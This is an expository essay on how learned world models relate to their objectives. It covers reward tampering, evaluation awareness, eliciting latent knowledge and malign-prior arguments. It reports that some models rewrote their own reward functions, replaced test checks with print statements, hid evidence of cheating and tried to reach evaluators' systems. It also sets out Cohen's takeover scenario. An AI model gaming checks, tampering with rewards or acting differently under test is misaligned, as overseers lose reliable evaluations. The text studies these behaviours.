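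Faulty measurement is unlikely to explain this. Gao and colleagues ran their software on 480 simple animations calculated from the correct laws, and the animations averaged 97.53 for physics. The scores are less reliable for ranking individual videos. When people compared videos from the same task, the software agreed with their ordering 51.6% of the time, although two people agreed with each other only 56.6% of the time.

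Human judges also find many errors in generated videos. Du, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, had experts examine videos from five models, each based on a real recording of a physical process. The experts found at least one visible error in 83.3% of videos filmed from outside the action and in 93.5% of those filmed from a participant's point of view. *PhysicsMind* (2026) recounts that an older test, Physics-IQ, had already shown that realistic pictures don't imply physical understanding. But Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited that test and revised 57.6% of its samples. The new ranking of six models had a correlation of 0.46 with the old one, which means that roughly a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places. It would be unwise to rely on such tests to decide which video model is best at physics.

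Description length may explain why the pictures are so much better than the motion. Nearly all the information in a video is in textures, edges and shading, as it was in the small images that Finzi and colleagues measured. A ball drawn slightly too high changes a few pixels in each frame, while a badly drawn wall changes thousands, so training corrects the wall first. Internet video also includes slow motion, cuts and cartoons, so objects in it don't all fall the same way. But a bad video doesn't prove that the network has no better model of physics, since the network trained on taxi routes had a good map of Manhattan and still made illegal turns.

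### Text that stops in a given year

A model trained only on text from before a certain date is isolated in time. Its training texts don't report later events, but they may still contain evidence about what was coming, as Müller's stopped Earth contained evidence about the stars. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how many bits per byte it needed to encode them. The number rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

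In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1700 to 1913, on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, encoding length stayed flat or fell slightly for recent events. Some of the rise in encoding length for the historical models may be due to unfamiliar wording rather than unforeseen events. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

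They also asked several models directly about events, counting an answer as correct if it added something true to the description in the question.

| Model | Texts end in | Correct about earlier events | Correct about later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

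The correct answers about later events may come from text written after the cutoff that leaked into the training data, rather than from foresight. Luo and colleagues traced two of them, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that a library had catalogued under the year of their first issue. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can also carry modern introductions and footnotes. The percentages are low partly because the models have poor recall. A model that recalls only a fifth of the events before its cutoff would probably fail to recall most leaked ones too.

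The clearest case of models inferring something beyond their cutoff comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained without modern text some example Python functions, then asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. Models of the same design trained on modern web text did far better, but that text contains code.

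### General relativity from the books of 1911

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him asking whether an AI system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could derive a theory like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

The first attempts at related tests have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on pre-1900 texts. Hla gave it experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment of a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. One answer described light as breaking up into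 many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model didn't develop this idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without the reasoning.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that we should expect such failures. If scientists made discoveries by searching for the shortest program that reproduces their observations, they would need observations that the old theory explains badly, and Einstein had very few. The best known was that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century further than Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer could add that correction to Newton's theory in a few dozen bits, probably fewer than a theory of curved spacetime adds. The apple video had the same problem. Zahavy concludes that language models cannot propose new axioms, as Einstein did, even if they could work out the consequences.

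The premise about Mercury is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Physicists in 1911 also had two contradictory theories, since Newton's gravity acts instantly and special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A program that contains both needs a rule for when to use each, and a single theory might be shorter. Compression could therefore favour general relativity even without new measurements, if the record includes the physics already in print. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told a reporter that the system had introduced new abstractions on a small scale, though it also combined ideas already in the literature, as 张 recounts.

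The historical models are also a poor test of what AI can do, because they are small and their texts are full of scanning errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a useful addition to Hassabis's test, which is to put AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether they can find simple theories there. In such worlds, later texts that slipped into the training data could not give away the answer.

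### A wide model in a narrow setting

Suppose someone trains a model on internet text and then tests it in isolation, giving it one prompt and no other input. The model's parameters still depend on the outside world, because training set them using text from that world. If the model still treats the prompt as something that occurs in a wider world, it may be able to tell whether the prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use.

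A model wouldn't need much evidence to suspect that a prompt was a test. If one prompt in a thousand were a test, a prompt whose wording had five independent features, each four times as common in tests as in ordinary use, would have about an even chance of being one.

Researchers have measured how well models recognize tests by asking them and by examining their activations. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each was a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, so guessing scores 0.5. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts other researchers' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could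 often identify the precise purpose of a test of its alignment.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the second method. A linear formula fitted to the activations of six models separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, at its best layer. The activations therefore differ between the two kinds of prompt, but a formula fitted to labelled examples might pick up the layout of exam questions without the model representing anything like "this is a test". Direct questions avoid that problem, but they may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise have ignored.

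Recognising a test is also separate from behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that larger models recognise tests better, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

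## What goes wrong when an objective is read from a sensor?

A language model that can tell a test from ordinary use treats its prompt as something people in a wider world wrote. An agent that maximises a reward can make a similar inference, because the reward also comes from outside the agent. The designers usually care about something in the world, such as a clean room or a cured patient, and a sensor, a program or a person converts it into a numerical reward.

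A local model extends only as far as the sensor. For example, a model of chess contains a board, legal moves and a reward for winning, but no computer that decides who has won, so an agent that plans with it can only try to win. A universe-scale model includes the sensor as a physical object, with a lens and a cable, so the agent can plan to alter it. A much smaller model also makes such plans possible if it extends slightly past the sensor.

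Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, calls reasoners "Cartesian" if they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment, and gives Solomonoff's method as the standard example. A reasoner without that boundary would treat itself and its inputs as physical things, which, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, are made of parts that can change. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares divided the task of building such an agent into two problems: inferring from sense data a universe that contains the agent, and achieving goals in that universe. An agent could infer that universe perfectly and still direct all its efforts at its own sensor.

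### A number on a box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a thought experiment that leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise the number.

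Two models explain every reward the agent has received so far. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent's own computation. As with BoMAI's two models of its reward, ordinary data fit both equally well while nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent could also consider a model in which the reward equals a signal in the cable.

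This agent can run an experiment, unlike the robot that saw only colours and could never find out whether it was handling cards or beads. If the box shows 0.6, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, which shows that the distal model is wrong. From then on, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever happens to the rest of the world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent of this kind can never separate a message from what it refers to. People may send a large reward because they are pleased with the state of the world, but no observation can refute the hypothesis that they were pleased by sending the reward instead.

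Designers might hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit, one in which the reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thinks enough such complications might make the proximal model too long for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like someone to investigate this.

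Which model is shorter depends on how much of the world the agent already models. For an agent that has only ever modelled chess, the distal model rewards winning, while the proximal model has to add a planet with a computer on it. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, the Solomonoff prior makes the proximal model about 10^301 times less likely. But an agent that already models cameras and computers can describe either model in a few more bits. The proximal model may even be shorter, because any universe-scale model needs a pointer to the agent's inputs, and the distal model also has to locate the box.

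A small difference in length between the models wouldn't stop an agent with a long future from running the experiment. In Cohen's example, an agent considers one model a billion times as likely as the other, which corresponds to a difference of 30 bits. If it has only five rewards left, it has no reason to test the models. But suppose it expects a trillion more rewards, a thousand a second for 32 years, and could raise each one by 0.1 if the less likely model is right. Its expected gain from testing is then 100, far more than the reward it would lose by holding up a sheet of paper.

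### Six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions, and Cohen describes agents and settings in which several of them fail.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | An agent trained for one narrow task |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and runs tests that are worth their cost | An agent designed to assume the worst plausible outcome |
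| It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model | A chess program |
| Experiments cost little | An agent that maximises only its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| A far more capable agent beats people in any contest that it can win | Cohen considers this one clear |

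The last two assumptions make a faulty objective dangerous to people. If an agent only fooled its own camera, someone would notice and switch the agent off, which would end its rewards. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore try to make its control of the camera permanent. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. One of the podcast's interviewers objects that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is hard, and nobody can safely test whether a much more capable agent would succeed.

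A more basic dispute is whether trained agents aim at reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that they need not, because training uses reward to select among possible agents, and the selected agent may never represent it. An interviewer compares this to breeding the best dog from each litter without any dog learning that a breeder is choosing. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent has to use the score on the screen to find out what each game rewards, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to alter that observation.

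This is a good reply for agents that have to learn new goals while they work, but it is weaker for a system that receives no more rewards after training. Earning high rewards also doesn't guarantee that an agent has any hypothesis about where the rewards come from, since some of the agents that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested earned high rewards with quite inaccurate models.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample too, because it selected people for having descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible. Cohen's explanation is that evolution is slow and can test a tendency only in real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for human behaviour to have adapted to them, but a training algorithm with a good world model could test an agent in imagined situations that have never occurred. If Cohen is right, wider world models make training more likely to produce agents that aim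 at the reward itself.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what four kinds of ideal agent would do if they could alter their own inputs. They placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action and a program, and the box applies the program to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

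In a second version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, so the agent has something to lose.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? | What if its code can change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its inputs | Yes, it sets the reward to 1 | It acts only to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its inputs | Yes, if faking is quicker | It may look for a safe place first, or pursue the real goal |
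| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Yes, it makes them predictable | It has to choose between watching for danger and predicting well |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | No | It protects itself but keeps exploring |

The reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 67%. The goal-seeking agent halves the value of its goal for each step it takes to get there. If it needs ten steps to actually reach the goal but only three to fake the right observations, it uses the box once the probability exceeds 1 in 128. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only its reward and still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world.

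The prediction-seeking agent has the same objective as a compressor. It can shorten the description of its future observations by modelling the world better or by making the observations simpler, and the second is easier for an agent that controls its inputs. Simplifying them would turn a connected channel into an isolated one. A language model in ordinary training can't simplify its observations this way because it doesn't choose its data.

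The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best design for a general AI system. That seems too generous, because an agent that seeks only information has no reason to do what people ask or to keep them safe. It might also find random noise as satisfying as a scientific discovery.

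### Trained models that interfere with their tests

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from gaming a badly chosen reward while leaving that process alone. A self-driving car tampers if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

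*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a condition under which tampering is the best policy. If a tampering action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and honest work always earns less than some limit below 1, an optimal agent tampers every time. This doesn't establish whether an agent will learn to tamper during training.

In some experiments, a model tampers with the check on its own work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a language model that was allowed, during training, to edit the program that checked its code. The model replaced the checks with print statements, so any solution passed. The researchers gave it this permission to make the behaviour easy to study, and they note that designers can usually withhold it.

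In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1% and adds that further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. It remains uncertain whether models would do this without such an artificial series of tasks.

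Cheating on tests is much easier to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that would take a person anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

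AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it analysed tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that in 72% of such episodes, the model's written reasoning includes an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Agents that modify their own software add a further risk, because later versions inherit any tampering with the code around the agent and the effects can build up. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines this risk.

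None of these models needed to represent the whole universe, because the tests were files or servers just outside the task. Keeping an agent's model local therefore gives no protection if its surroundings include whatever grades it. These results are also weak evidence for Cohen's argument in particular, because a model under evaluation usually receives no reward for passing. It may just have learned in training to finish tasks by making the checks pass.

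### Rewards computed from beliefs

A designer who wants to reward a diamond and not a picture of one has to specify where the diamond is in the agent's model. A universe-scale model already has a pointer to the agent's inputs, but the objective needs a second pointer to what people care about, in this case the diamond. A wrong pointer to the inputs gives wrong predictions, so observations correct it, but they don't correct the pointer to the diamond in the same way.

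Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, but the reward function counts them only from the agent's camera image, which covers four squares at a time. On two special squares, the agent can stick a small picture of a diamond or a rock onto its lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

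A reward function with access to the whole history of actions and observations could prevent this by rewarding only the right moves (one step up, one step to the right, then stop). But anyone who could write that function could program the moves directly.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical solution, computing the reward from the agent's belief state. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, all the pictures fall off its lens and its view is clear again. To predict what it would then see, the agent has to track the real diamond even while the lens is covered. A reward computed from this part of the belief state gives the agent nothing for fake diamonds.

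The solution works only if the diamond can affect some future observation. If the pictures were permanent, the agent could drop the diamond from its model without predicting any worse. A universe-scale model has an advantage because its simulation contains the diamond whether or not it ever appears on camera again.

But the reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and a universe-scale model makes that harder. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictor represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first predictor would encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the second. If a model stores the positions of particles, the reward function needs code to identify a diamond among them, just as Hutter's pointer needed code to identify a star.

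Further training can change the format of the predictor's beliefs, so an agent that anticipates this may try to prevent its predictor from changing. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current predictor will choose all its future actions. Their proof assumes that the beliefs don't directly affect the outside world, which would be false if people read the beliefs and switched the agent off when they saw something alarming.

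### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) accept that a predictor's beliefs may have an unfamiliar format, and look for a way to train a network to answer questions about those beliefs. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

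Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look good, but to predict it correctly, the system must have represented the tampering in some form. Extra cameras would make such actions harder to hide, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because the system might find plans complicated enough to get past those as well.

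They consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers agree in training, because people judge the simple cases correctly, but differ when the diamond is gone and the video still shows it. The agent with the magic box had the same choice between a fact and its appearance. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator,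 because it reproduces them and so fits the data better than the direct translator.

A predictor with a wide model is more likely to represent the theft in detail, which gives the direct translator more to report. The direct translator may also need a longer program, since the predictor's concepts can be further from human ones. But a predictor that models the people around the vault already contains much of what the human simulator needs. A preference for short programs could then select the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

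In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected that within a year they would either make significant progress or see clearly why the problem is hard. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, has since turned to a more indirect approach, which one of its researchers explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The plan is to record the structure that forms in a network during training and use it to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe. The researchers can already estimate the average output of one simple type of network, for typical parameters, more efficiently than by running it on sample inputs.

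They want to watch the training because the finished parameters may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, analysing them after training might never reveal what the network knows.

The part of the plan most similar to the reporter is a method for detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a video of a diamond from a tampered-with camera. The researcher can't explain how the method would work, doubts that any colleague can, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner".

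### World models with named parts

Designers wouldn't need a translator if they built the world model so that they could locate objects in it from the start. They could then write a function that counts the diamonds in a predicted world, without counting photographs of diamonds, and the agent would choose actions that increase the count.

Modular induction, a 2025 proposal, aims to compress the world into separate parts that match human concepts, such as one for mugs and another for tables. But minimising the total description length tends to produce one undivided program. A single program that generates everything can share code throughout, so apart from small constants it is never longer than a collection of separate programs.

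A limit on the size of each part would prevent this only if the parts couldn't combine to form a general-purpose computer. If they could, one of them could take the undivided program as its input and run it. The limit would then have no effect unless it also applied to inputs, but some complicated objects may need long inputs. The proposal doesn't solve this problem, and so far it covers only worlds where nothing changes.

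In September 2025, *Research Agenda* proposed building a "standalone" world model, with no agent attached, that people could read like a large computer program. The proposal also relies on compression, but it measures length in a language people already understand, such as Python. If the shortest description of the world needs unfamiliar concepts, the compressor has to define them in Python first. The author expects the shortest definitions to consist of small steps that a person can follow, and argues that an opaque neural network should never be the shortest option because each of its parameters would add to the length.

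That last step is doubtful. AlphaZero's network is large, but the Alignment Research Center's researcher points out that a short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. A few pages of readable Python can therefore generate a network that nobody can interpret. Limiting the program's running time would exclude some of these cases, because training a network takes far longer than using it.

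A standalone model of the whole world would be the most likely to contain the concepts people care about, but it would also contain people and AI systems. A commenter on *Research Agenda* warns that simulated agents might suspect they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is reading it. The author suggests leaving agents out of the data, which might be possible for a model that covers only biology or physics. The commenter doubts this would work, because agents have influenced nearly all the observations we have. Even a table of physical measurements comes from instruments that people chose and built, so it may not be fully isolated from their influence.

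Another commenter thinks the plan needs something close to a complete solution to program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data. The author divided the work into three problems and reported that the theory for the first, learning high-level concepts from low-level data, was well developed. The author understood how a system might recognise a known concept in a new form but hadn't formalised this, and had barely begun work on dividing raw data into suitable training sets.

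Even if the model is perfectly readable, someone has to specify which states of the world are good. The Alignment Research Center's researcher considers this the most neglected part of the organisation's work. In the version this researcher finds most plausible, an AI system helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The system would have to improve the world by the user's standards without manipulating the user into approving, so the user's judgement would need the same protection as the camera in front of the magic box.

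## Can an objective be defined by predicting a recorded person?

Some proposals avoid writing down what people value by letting a particular person decide. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes one such objective. A person sits in a closed room while instruments record everything that reaches the person and everything the person does in response. The simplest model that reproduces this record then stands for the person. An AI system pursues whatever goal the model would describe in a better situation, with plenty of time and a powerful computer to help. Nobody has to calculate the model's output exactly, because the system can act on its best guess.

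This objective doesn't need a pointer to a diamond, because the person can think about diamonds. It also avoids inferring wishes from behaviour, which is ambiguous: someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. That judgement depends on whether the simplest model of the record is a model of the person.

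### When the simplest model of a person is a universe

Four months earlier, Christiano (2011) had warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may simulate all of it and look up what the person does.

Suppose the person types 14,000 characters an hour, like BoMAI's operator. A local model that predicts English and the person's habits well still needs 1 extra bit per character to specify the text, while a universe program is 250,000 bits longer but needs no extra bits. The universe program then gives the shorter total description after 18 hours of typing. If events are random, it must also encode the chance events that shaped the person's memories as they show up in the text, so it might take far longer to become the shorter description, or never do so.

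A universe program could predict the person perfectly and still be useless for defining an objective, because the definition depends on how the person would respond to inputs they never received. A model of a brain has inputs at the eyes and ears that someone could connect to an imaginary library. A simulation of the universe contains only what actually happened, and in it the person eventually leaves the room and goes home. Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the laws of physics don't determine how to insert an input into a simulated world, so a program that accepts inputs needs extra rules for this. The shortest rule that fits the record might change what the screen in the room displays. But the simulation would also contain the colleagues outside, who might open the door after a week and ask what was going on. The output would then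 depend on the rest of the world's reactions as well as the person's conclusions.

Christiano also warns about a simulator with far more computing power than we have. If the shortest program that outputs the record describes the simulator's universe, the simulator can change the person's inputs or decide what the person appears to say.

### Short programs that contain agents

In 2016, Christiano developed this second warning into an argument that the Solomonoff prior is *malign*, meaning that agents with their own aims control a substantial share of its predictions. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu introduces the idea with an imaginary version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. Nearly every short program in this language would be ordinary Python code inside quotation marks, plus a command to run it. Any security features of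 the outer language would be lost, because the quoted code would do the computation. Similarly, the shortest program for predicting a person's typing might simulate another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

The argument starts from how little code a universe may need. Programmers competing to write short programs have written the Game of Life in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, for a total of about 16 bytes. To allow for error, Xu estimates that a universe with intelligent agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes. These estimates are guesses, because although a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life.

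Agents who discover that their physics is very simple can infer that their universe has a large weight in the Solomonoff prior. If people in another universe use this prior for an important decision, the agents have a motive to control the cell that the program reads, because they can then influence that decision. They would simulate other universes, look for people about to rely on such a predictor, and write the same data that those people have observed. Their program would keep its weight as long as the data matched. At the decisive moment, they would write something else, such as a false report that the recorded person wants us to build machines that serve the agents.

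Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for years and then switches to a lie need not be longer than one that never switches, because the program contains only a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide when to lie. Producing a civilisation and all its simulations would take an enormous number of steps, but the Solomonoff prior ignores running time.

The agents can also concentrate on the data that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior in which the agents' universe has a short description, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By these estimates, ignoring all other data saves 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies the weight of the agents' program by between a billion and a trillion.

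Xu also guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, far more than the 1,000 bytes for the agents' universe. The agents' program has to reproduce that megabyte too, so the comparison is less helpful than it seems.

### The agents need a pointer as well

Christiano originally argued, in part, that the plain model of our data is long because it has to specify a particular sensor on a particular planet, so a shorter program could exist. Cohen and Hutter reply that agents who imitate the sensor's data first have to choose that sensor from everything they could imitate, which takes just as many bits. They also propose a competing model that makes the same choice without any agents.

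| Explanation of the record | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Plain model | The laws of our universe and a pointer to the person |
| Direct choice | What makes a prediction important and exploitable, and which such prediction this is |
| Distant agents | A universe with agents, where to read its output, the agents' decision to imitate such predictions, and which prediction this is |

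Picking out this prediction takes the same bits whether it is chosen directly or by the distant agents. The agents' program is therefore shorter than the direct one only if specifying their universe, its output rule and their decision to interfere takes fewer bits than defining an important and exploitable prediction. Cohen and Hutter consider this very unlikely. Intelligent beings needn't interfere, since the scheme takes a lot of resources, its benefits lie in another universe, and they would never find out whether it had worked.

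Xu's guesses leave the result more open. If the agents' universe and output rule take 16 bytes, that is 128 bits. If one such civilisation in a million decides to interfere, that adds 20 bits, for a total of 148. Defining an important prediction in 148 bits, less than 19 characters of text, seems very hard. If the universe and output rule take 1,000 bytes, a direct definition could use a thousand characters of code without exceeding the agents' total, and it might well be shorter. Cohen and Hutter are right that the pointer gives the agents no advantage over a direct choice, but the rest of the comparison depends on unknown numbers.

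The agents also have to find out where the program reads its output. Cohen argues in the discussion under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that they can't. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Nothing the agents can observe depends on these instructions, so they face 3^80 equally likely possibilities and have about a 1 in 2^127 chance of picking the right one.

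Christiano answers that the agents could write their message in many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter, the most energetic events in their universe, and the views of a quadrillion cameras. Few output rules would read any of these, but Christiano expects even fewer would read an ordinary camera that nobody designed for the purpose. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents would have to guess blindly. It still requires a civilisation willing to keep sending messages forever without a reply, though one that chose to do so with a probability of only 1% would lose just 7 bits.

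Cohen and Hutter add that if the agents' program were the simplest explanation, we should believe that something like a demon controls our observations. Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument for a similar reason, and explains what changed in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The Solomonoff prior allows for data from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the plain model needs extra bits to place its sensor on an inhabited planet. People don't find this location surprising because they know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it. Agents who imitate only decision-makers don't need most of these extra bits.

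Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and provide enough computing power to simulate other universes. The agents have to care a lot about those universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Someone who keeps seeing no interference should become more confident that none is coming, though this could take many years. Wei Dai objects that the agents could restart each altered simulation from an undisturbed copy, so their combined weight wouldn't have to fall. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

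A commenter on Jessica Taylor's essay *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a way to give the plain model the same advantage. If programs could include the predictor's own source code without getting much longer, a simulation of our universe could find the sensor by searching for a computer that runs this code.

### A year in a sealed room

Taylor's essay describes a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room. People outside give a predictor sensor data and ask it what the person will say at the end of the year, so they can use the answer now. Ideally, the predictor would model only the person and the room.

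Taylor argues that aliens could influence the prediction even if the predictor's model includes the fact that it runs on a computer in a physical universe, which removes the problem that persuaded Wyeth. They could use a few of their galaxies to build "zoos", real planets that resemble Earth, with tiny robots that influence what the person in the room says. If zoos outnumber natural Earths, the predictor should expect an answer that aliens have chosen. Designers could give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but they would have to specify in advance which parts of the universe matter. Taylor is pessimistic about getting this right.

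Limiting computation looks more promising, because a zoo needs a large universe around it. Taylor doubts that a speed prior would be enough. It penalizes simulating a universe only slightly, and a program could also avoid simulating the aliens by combining our physics with a general method of reasoning that estimates the chance that Earth is in a zoo. Such a program could be both short and fast. A commenter asks how it would know what the aliens want the person to say. This is a strong objection, since estimating that interference is likely takes much less computation than working out the message that would manipulate the people outside.

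Christiano suggests that a much steeper penalty might work. In a neural network without *weight sharing*, each step of the calculation has its own parameters, so every extra step lengthens the network's description. Christiano thinks such networks are probably benign. This doesn't cover transformers, which apply the same parameters at every position in a text. Taylor leaves open whether a similar argument could cover networks that reuse parameters.

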